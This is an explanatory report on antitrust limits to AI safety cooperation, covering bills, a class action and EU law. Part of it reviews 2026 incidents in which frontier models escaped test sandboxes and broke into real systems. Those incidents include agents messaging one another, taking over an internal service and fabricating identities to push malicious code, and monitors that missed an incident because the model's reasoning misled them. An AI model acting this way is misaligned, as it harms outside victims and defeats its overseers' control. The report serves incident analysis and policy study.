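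Sharing test methods is also fairly safe. Competitors have long developed technical standards together, and the federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the work of standards organisations. But companies can use a standard to shut out competitors. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, argued that plastic conduit was a fire hazard and packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people who voted to keep it out of the association's model code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust law.

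AI companies could do something similar by requiring every developer to be able to shut down all copies of its model. No developer of open models could meet that standard, however harmless its models were. The planned Standards Authority would be in a stronger legal position if developers outside the founding group could comment on its tests and challenge the results.

Sharing release dates is much riskier. Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model in March and learns privately that Google's will not be ready until June. OpenAI could wait three months without losing many customers. It might spend the time on safety, but customers would get the model later, and a plaintiff could use the message as evidence of an agreement to delay. Exchanging information is not usually illegal per se, but courts are especially wary when a few competitors privately exchange future plans. A company that wants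 to warn a rival about a dangerous capability can usually describe the danger without giving a release date.

An agreement to delay a model is the most likely to be illegal, because it resembles a classic restriction of output. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to types of agreement they have little experience with, and a joint pause for safety might qualify. The companies could then try to justify the agreement, but they would still have to overcome the precedent set by *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

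The way companies arrange a pause also matters. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work. They all resume once they have met certain safety conditions. Felstead examines four versions:

| Version | How it works | Likely position under Section 1 |
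|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if one of their models fails | High risk of per se illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Each company has its own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Still risky, but fixed tests and an independent auditor would strengthen the case for the rule of reason |
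| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires the pause | Complying does not violate antitrust law |

Anthropic's six-week delay seems to have been a voluntary pause, since Anthropic chose it without making it depend on a rival's response. The delay would have been harder to defend if Amodei had privately offered to wait on condition that Altman waited too. That difficulty is unfortunate for safety, because a conditional offer could give a worried company more reason to stop.

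Carrying out OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it might also create an illegal agreement. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly help a rival without the rival's consent.

### Why company lawyers are cautious

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue a company that violates antitrust law. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times their losses if they win. An in-house lawyer also has a personal reason for caution, because a lawsuit over a shared warning would be visible and expensive, whereas few people would ever learn about a warning that the lawyer stopped.

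In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000 and did not mention AI, but they explained how the agencies assessed joint projects and acknowledged that competitors sometimes need to work together. The withdrawal made it harder for the companies' lawyers to predict what the agencies would object to, though it did not make any collaboration illegal.

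Companies can still ask for individual advice. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed project, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. Just Security reports that both procedures often take months. Companies can also limit their liability by notifying the government of a joint research venture, but this works best for formal projects. It would not suit two engineers who need to share information about a new attack the same day.

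Months of waiting would matter much less for a permanent arrangement. The companies planning the Standards Authority have been discussing it since the summer, so they have had time to request a business review letter. It is not publicly known whether they did.

The agencies have asked for public comments on replacing the 2000 guidelines. Several organisations, including the research group RAND, urged them to cover AI security. No new guidance on AI safety cooperation appears to have come out by early December 2026. In mid-November, most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but many thought guidance would help. One stressed that the agencies would have to answer companies promptly.

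Developers complained about this uncertainty well before the events of 2026. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what safety coordination antitrust law permitted. The same year, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, cautious lawyers at leading companies would block most contact between ordinary staff. The Frontier Model Forum's reluctance to discuss countermeasures against distillation fits that prediction. But the Forum's exchange of jailbreaks shows that lawyers can approve regular contact if its scope is narrow enough.

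### The cybersecurity precedent

Cybersecurity companies had a similar problem a decade earlier. They saw attacks that could also hit their competitors, but some lawyers advised them that sharing the details might violate antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing."

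The statement gave the federal agencies' view, but it could not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the act may have changed little about what was legal but made the law much clearer.

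The act does not cover many of the dangers that concern AI developers. Stolen login details for an AI company's servers are an ordinary cyber threat, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to fit into a law about computer networks. The same is true of evidence that a model tries to avoid being shut down.

The precedent supports an exemption for sharing warnings much better than one for delaying products. Banks that exchange details of an attack can keep serving customers as usual, whereas AI developers that agree to hold back their models give customers less, at least for a time.

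### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect both kinds of cooperation. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a House version. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks that companies could work together to reduce:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distils, weaponises or develops AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
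2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself, or helps improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above.
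6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the outcomes above or that benefits one of the four countries.

Most of the urgent warnings developers might send each other would fit this list, including warnings about a jailbreak for biological weapons or a model that can escape its test environment. Many of the problems OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025, such as flattery and false answers, would not, but companies could still share those under ordinary antitrust law.

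For the listed risks, companies could exchange information or provide help such as software, data or staff. They would have to act in good faith and exclusively to address the risk, though an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve another purpose. A recipient would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of what it learned. A company that passed a rival's warning to its sales team, for example, could lose its protection.

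The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI. Before starting, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the scope of the restriction. They could begin as soon as they had sent it, without waiting for an answer. This would help in an emergency, but a delay could be well under way before officials understood its effects.

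Under the bill, companies that were sued would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk. They would have to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely true than not. Even a company with a strong case might have to hand over internal messages and go through an expensive trial before a court accepted its defence.

Motives could be difficult to prove. Suppose three companies postpone their models for two months because of a new cyber danger, and one of them was already short of chips. A court could conclude from an internal message welcoming the extra time that a substantial part of that company's purpose was commercial. The risk of such a finding would discourage abuse, but it might also discourage honest companies from joining a delay that would benefit them commercially.

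The Justice Department could seek an injunction to stop cooperation that violates antitrust law. The companies would lose their protection if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the department showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The department might argue, for instance, that a long American pause would let a less careful Chinese developer take the lead. Harm to customers alone would not remove the protection if the companies had met the other conditions.

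The bill would keep notices to the Justice Department secret. The department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction and to pursue one, and it could not release them under freedom of information law. Secrecy makes sense when a notice describes a flaw that attackers could exploit, but the bill would also hide the existence and length of the delay from the public. Customers could still sue over conduct the bill does not protect, but they might not know that the companies had agreed to anything. If Congress changed the bill to allow it, the department could publish the companies' names and the length of each delay without revealing a flaw.

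The sponsors' description also slightly overstates the bill's limits. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that "stays illegal". In the bill itself, this list limits only the protection for exchanging information and assistance, not the protection for agreed delays and restrictions. An ordinary cartel would still fail the test of purpose, but companies that jointly refused to supply a customer might argue that they were limiting the use of AI for security reasons.

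### The attempt to use the defence bill

Schiff and Banks had first tried to attach their proposal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Congressional Record for 13 July prints their amendment and notes that it was "ordered to lie on the table". In the Senate, that phrase means that an amendment is available for later consideration, not that senators have rejected it.

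The amendment protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The bill that followed ten days later also protects the agreement to delay. Its sponsors added distillation to the list of foreign threats. This fits their presentation of the bill as mostly a defence against Chinese copying. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) scarcely mentions that American companies could use the bill to hold back their own models.

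The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version was still stalled, according to MeriTalk. On 15 September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Schiff-Banks proposal was now part of an annual defence bill. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by Claims Journal, the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim.

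Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption was no longer certain to stay in the bill. Neither the exemption nor the separate bill appears to have become law by early December, so companies cannot rely on either.

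### The class action of September 2026

Amodei's call for a slowdown led to a lawsuit six days later. On 18 September, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California.

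The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, mainly on the day of Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded in agreement that day. According to *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, by the legal blogger Eastman (2026), the subscribers also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier.

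Their theory of harm is that subscribers pay every month partly because the models keep improving. If the companies agree to improve them more slowly than competition would require, subscribers get less for the same money. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $10 each, tripled damages would total $600 million.

The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed. Neither Altman's nor Musk's public reply to Amodei set a date or a limit on training, and people can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. OpenAI's statement that the companies had been in contact for several weeks helps the subscribers more, because it shows that the companies had an opportunity to reach a private understanding. But they may have discussed only testing standards.

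Proving harm may be difficult too. Only six days passed between the essay and the lawsuit, which left little time for subscribers to lose anything measurable. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's later delay could give the plaintiffs more evidence of harm, but each company presents its delay as its own decision.

The subscribers do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. This is sensible, because US law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to private agreements between profit-seeking companies. His complaint is therefore partly about who should make safety decisions.

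As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether the case can proceed. If it does, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the summer talks, and those messages might reveal far more than the companies have announced. That possibility may already be making staff careful about what they write to competitors.

### Does the law really keep companies silent?

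In his September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them, perhaps with "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving people more confidence in its safety, and his colleague Chris Lehane agreed.

The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. He points to several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. He is probably right about warnings and test methods. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, apparently without trouble from antitrust authorities.

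Supporters of the Schiff-Banks bill think that fear of competition law still prevents much useful cooperation. Just Security gives the example of government testing. A recent executive order called for a voluntary 30-day government review before developers release new frontier models, and officials had reportedly considered 90 days. Several companies might accept the longer period if their rivals did too, since a company that waited alone might lose customers for two months. But agreeing on it could look like a joint restriction of output, so the law does seem to be a real obstacle here.

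Google is the only frontier developer that the two senators' offices name as a supporter of the bill. The other named supporters include technology trade groups, conservative think tanks and AI safety organisations. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, argued that legal protection would take away companies' "excuse for staying silent". The bill could therefore be useful even if companies exaggerate their legal worries, because it would make it easier to tell whether fear of the law was keeping them silent.

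Others suspect that the companies want an exemption for commercial reasons. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He reasoned that new rules could keep newcomers out of the market, and an exemption would let the established companies cooperate inside it (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion, but a company lawyer could hardly ignore it, because the FTC is one of the two agencies that enforce antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request "a ruse".

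Ferguson's concern applies more to agreed delays than to shared warnings. A new developer loses little when two larger ones tell each other about a jailbreak, although it would be better off if they told it too. But an agreement on how fast everyone may advance could protect the companies that are already ahead.

One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts argued that agencies can correct outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repair a bad law, which matters in a field that changes this quickly. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, because developers had already shown that their incentives did not lead them to prevent the danger. Regulation would also have a legal advantage, since companies that slow down because a law requires it do not need an agreement with each other.

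Congress could protect warnings and test methods first and deal with delays separately. The 2015 act offers a tested model for sharing information, and exempting that sharing would do little harm to customers. Delays need stronger conditions, such as a time limit and a public notice with the dangerous details removed, neither of which the Schiff-Banks bill requires.

### European Union law

European law reaches many of the same results through different rules. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can be much looser than a contract. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish one. An American executive who privately tells a rival about a release date could therefore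 create legal risk in Europe too.

Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 lets companies try to justify even a serious restriction. They must show that the restriction improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. Companies that agreed to a pause could argue that safer models meet the first two conditions, but they would have more trouble showing that enough competition remained if all the leading developers took part.

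The EU also exempts some joint research in advance. According to Regulation 2023/1066, which Felstead quotes, such research is most likely to promote progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Two developers might use the exemption to build safety tests together. But competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent, a limit leading developers could easily exceed. The exemption also does not normally cover agreements to limit output or sales.

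A US exemption would not protect companies from the European Commission, which can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover. If American developers agreed to delay a model everywhere, their lawyers would have to defend the agreement under European law as well.

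## Whether warnings travelled when models broke out of tests in 2026

Competition law leaves developers room to warn each other about flaws, so the accidents of 2026 are a fair test of their private channels. During security tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real systems belonging to outsiders. All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so each could have warned the other three in confidence.

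Most of the cases were caused by a configuration error in test environments at Irregular, a San Francisco company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The environments should have been offline, but the error left them connected to the internet. Models that were supposed to attack made-up companies found real ones and treated them as part of the exercise. In tests of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, a made-up target shared its name with a real business or website.

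OpenAI's models escaped from the company's test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, gave models internet access on purpose, and some of them used it to target real people and organisations.

### The dates

The table combines the companies' and AISI's own reports with news coverage. "Unknown" means the date is not established; someone may still have been told.

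| Case | When it happened | Developer found out | Victim told | Government told | Other developers told privately | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6, at Irregular | January | August | By 9 September | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three other models, at Irregular | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini, at Irregular | May | Late July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September |
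| Meta, at Irregular | Unknown | Unknown, probably late July | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August |
| OpenAI, at Irregular | Unknown | 29 July | By 4 August | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | 20 July | Unknown | Unknown | 21 July |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models, at AISI | 25 to 28 July | OpenAI 3 August, Anthropic unknown | GitHub by 4 August | 28 July (AISI is a government body) | Unknown | 4 August |
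| OpenAI, later escape | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) dates Meta's statement to Wednesday 5 August, while the Associated Press puts it a day later. The dates of the later OpenAI escape are too uncertain to support either side of the argument below.

The columns for governments and other developers are the emptiest. The companies have been fairly open about when they told their victims and the public, but none appears to have published the date of a private warning to a competitor.

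### What prompted each company to look

The first alarm came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that AI agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of the credentials matched ones its attacker had taken.

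OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the review in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. Anthropic told Irregular about them on 27 July. Until the review, neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online.

The warning then spread privately and quickly. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July about a break-in by one of its models. An Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Those developers included Google and probably Meta, since Irregular told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved the problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

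This is the clearest example in 2026 of a private safety warning that reached several frontier developers. It went through a supplier they shared rather than directly between competitors. Irregular was well placed to pass it on because it knew which customers had used the faulty environments, which Anthropic may not have known. But a supplier can do this only when the fault is in something it supplies, and Irregular learned of this fault from a customer.

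Anthropic found its fourth incident in August because it was assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. The incident was a break-in from January, the earliest known case. Anthropic had searched in good faith in July after being alerted, but had missed the set of transcripts that included the break-in. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

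On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI told OpenAI six days later.

No company appears to have said that a private message from a competitor led it to search. The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have said whether any member used its exchange to report a break-in.

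### Did the warnings fail, or was it too late to warn?

Four companies had accidents over about half a year, most of them with the same supplier, Irregular. For the Irregular cases with known dates, the dates suggest that the accidents happened before anyone knew enough to send a warning, not that the companies failed to warn one another. Anthropic, for example, could not have warned Google in April about an accident it did not discover until late July, about two months after Gemini's break-ins.

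In those cases, the companies failed to look for the problem. Anthropic's records contained the evidence from the start, and staff found the first three incidents within about a day of beginning the review. Anthropic has acknowledged that checking the internet connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped to expose the problem sooner. A competitor could have helped without knowing about Irregular's error. A message such as "make sure your test machines are really offline" might have been enough at any time after January.

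OpenAI is the company that could most plausibly have sent such a message before July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe several early signs:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
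- On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of a service inside the research environment, and they shut that service down.
- On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the service's software to its maker, JFrog.
- On 7 July the cybersecurity tests resumed, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

The people who led the response on 5 July did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were, so the warning did not spread within OpenAI before it could reach another company. OpenAI promptly told JFrog about the software flaw, as is customary. But it does not appear to have told other developers then that its own agents had found and used the flaw, which was more important for them to know.

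A warning from OpenAI in late May would have come too late for the January and April cases, and probably for Google's, but it might have prevented later accidents. Meta's case and OpenAI's case at Irregular have no published dates, and Anthropic has dated only the earliest of the three incidents it disclosed in July. If some of the undated accidents happened in June or July, the argument that a warning could have helped is much stronger.

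Developers had public warnings about what models could do. In April Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted environment after researchers told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and test results had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. On 20 July, a day before its main disclosure, OpenAI described another unreleased model that had repeatedly left its test environment, as Enterprise DNA (2026) reports. The April report did not lead Anthropic itself to check whether its other tests were sealed. Developers can evidently read general news that models can escape without acting on it, whereas OpenAI's account of an actual break-in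 had a much quicker effect.

### The weekend of 25 July

Judging by the dates, a warning could most plausibly have worked in the AISI case. On Friday 24 July, Anthropic established that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real systems during tests. The next day, AISI started a test in which Mythos 5 had open internet access and no cyber filters. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious, the model invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

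If Anthropic had called AISI on the Friday, AISI could have postponed the test or watched it more closely. Even a call on the Sunday might have let AISI cut the test short. Neither organisation appears to have said whether Anthropic called.

Anthropic has a fair defence for not warning AISI. It had known about the incidents for only a day, it did not notify its own victims until the Monday, and it may not have known that AISI was about to run this test. A warning about accidental internet access would also have been useless to AISI, which had granted access deliberately. A warning that Mythos 5 might attack real systems when it got stuck would have been useful, but Anthropic did not yet see the incidents that way.

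AISI also had a public warning, since OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack four days before the test began. AISI has since admitted that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of open internet access as models improved. A private call might have been harder to overlook than a blog post, but the information AISI already had should have made it pause.

### How the lessons spread afterwards

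Most of the companies published quickly once they knew about their accidents. OpenAI published one day after linking its agents to the accident at Hugging Face. Anthropic took six days to disclose its first three incidents, and OpenAI took six to disclose its case at Irregular. Google waited about seven weeks and confirmed its case only when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for the delay. The delay probably did not endanger other developers, because Irregular had already alerted them and Anthropic had published the cause. But it kept the public from learning how widespread the problem was while governments and companies were debating how to respond.

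Developers also wanted more than they had been told. In late July, Fortune (2026) described pressure on OpenAI from security researchers, executives and nearly everyone else in the industry to share what it had learned. That pressure is hard to explain if competitors were already getting full private briefings. In the disclosure OpenAI (2026) published on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that safety would not be solved by "any single company working in secret". He could be expected to say this because his company sells open access to AI, but the events of the next week supported his view.

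Anthropic's first account, published quickly, was partly wrong. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, arguing that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly carried on. They concluded that its reasoning had been biased towards whatever interpretation let it continue, and that it had acted recklessly. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. A competitor that had read only the July account might have fixed its network settings without changing how it trained its models.

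The September report also contains the best evidence that one developer learned from another's accident. Anthropic built new tests based on its own incidents and those other companies had disclosed, including one test inspired by the attack on Hugging Face. In a simulated test with no solution inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Any developer that relies on such monitors can use that finding, and Anthropic published the transcript for others to study.

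OpenAI promised in August to bring together other developers, government institutes and independent evaluators to improve shared testing practices. It also said it would set up clearer procedures for notifying others about incidents in outside tests. Irregular began a paper on how to run such tests safely. These steps are sensible, but the need for clearer procedures suggests that the companies were largely improvising in July.

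### Records that would settle the question

The dates of the remaining test runs would help most. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic must have them, since each has investigated its own incidents, and publishing them would not help an attacker. If every run at Irregular took place before late May, earlier warnings between developers could have done little more than speed up the search. If several took place in July, after OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal service, the silence between companies looks much worse.

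Irregular could publish when the error first appeared and when it notified each customer. The Frontier Model Forum could say whether any member submitted a warning about escaping models between May and July, and when the other members opened it. This information would help show whether a company received a warning before a break-in and failed to act on it, or knew of the danger and failed to warn others. If the Forum's log were empty, companies might have stayed silent or might not yet have noticed anything, so the log would have to be compared with internal alerts like those OpenAI has described.

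Messages between Anthropic and AISI from 24 to 28 July would answer the narrower question about that weekend. METR may be able to see Anthropic's side of them, because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Google and Meta do not appear to have announced a comparable outside review of their cases.

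## What public reporting and binding agreements add

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 break-ins comes from companies that decided for themselves what to disclose and when. The main complaint about private safety channels is that companies also decide what counts as a risk, who hears about it and what to do. For instance, the public had no say in which three kinds of information the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to exchange. If a member finds a flaw in its model, a start-up whose model has the same flaw cannot ask for a warning it does not know about, and customers cannot object to a decision to keep selling the member's model.

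This objection applies even when companies act in good faith. Suppose six companies find that their models can help criminals break into hospital networks, share their findings and honestly conclude that their filters are good enough. If they are wrong, hospitals will bear much of the loss without having had a chance to ask for a delay or prepare their defences. The companies also have a financial interest in that conclusion, since a stricter standard would cost them sales.

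### The White House's unpublished framework

Involving the government does not necessarily solve this problem. On 4 August 2026, White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss a voluntary framework under which the government would test new models before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot look up which of two conflicting press accounts is correct. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the government would get a model at least 30 days before release, while Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it would have up to 30 days.

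According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies would submit models almost ready for launch. The government would hold them in high-security environments, log access in detail and restrict use even by the developer's own staff. The public does not know which "trusted partners" will get early access to the most powerful models.

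There are good security reasons to keep part of this secret. President Trump's June order had already allowed officials to classify the tests that determine which models the framework covers, and it left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency. A published set of hacking tests could show foreign intelligence services what the agency looks for, and perhaps which weaknesses it knows about. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

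These are much better reasons for hiding the tests than for hiding the rules. Without revealing any test questions, the government could say how long a review may last, how it chooses trusted partners and how a company can challenge a decision.

The secrecy has bothered people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stricter federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared that the administration was creating a licensing system in secret. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had also called for a framework with "defined criteria" and "timelines".

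The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That spares their makers some work, but smaller developers complain that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, so the others could not raise this concern before officials settled the terms. When a US agency makes formal rules, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments.

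### Confidential exchange in nuclear power and aviation

Two older industries have safety reporting systems that keep many reports confidential but are backed by a public authority. Each system began after an accident that a warning from another company might have prevented.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut the flow of emergency cooling water. They realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Those operators made the same mistake 18 months later, and part of their reactor's core melted.

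The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and every operator of an American commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant, watches people work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO shares the grade with the chief executives of all the member companies, but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account, so a poor grade can raise a company's premiums.

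The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the outside regulator, licenses the plants, keeps its own inspectors at each one, publishes their findings and can shut a reactor down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better after the regulator acted.

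The NRC can read INPO's reports without having to publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold some of these reports from a campaign group, partly because companies might stop volunteering information if it became public. The public therefore sees the NRC's own findings but not what operators tell each other.

Aviation had a similar failure. On 1 December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way of warning TWA's.

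The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff can call a pilot for more information, then remove names and other identifying details. They send urgent alerts to those who can fix a hazard and put the anonymous reports in a public database.

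A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident or the pilot has a recent violation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. Its conclusions about the cause cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can be blunt about what went wrong without deciding who owes damages.

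People in these industries have reason to be candid because whoever receives a confidential report usually cannot punish them for an honest mistake. Staying silent is also risky, since radar or a flight recorder may expose a pilot's error anyway, and an NRC inspector may find a fault that a plant manager failed to mention. People who report also gain protection from a fine or news of a fault at another plant.

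Frontier AI lacks several of these conditions. Nuclear operators mostly sold power in separate regions when they founded INPO, and a serious accident at one plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers would also suffer from a disaster at a competitor, but they compete for the same customers, who may switch developers after a smaller embarrassment. No American agency licenses frontier models or keeps inspectors at the companies that make them.

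AI also changes much faster, and a developer would replace its models several times during a two-year inspection cycle like INPO's. Experts still disagree about what a safe model looks like. A detailed account of a jailbreak can also help an attacker use it, whereas a pilot's account of misreading a chart does not help anyone crash an aircraft. An AI version of NASA's database would therefore have to leave out the prompts that made many of its reports useful.

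### Reporting duties in California, New York and the European Union

Governments have begun to require reports from frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for makers of the riskiest general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those makers a year later. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the deadlines and penalties in the state laws.

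| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
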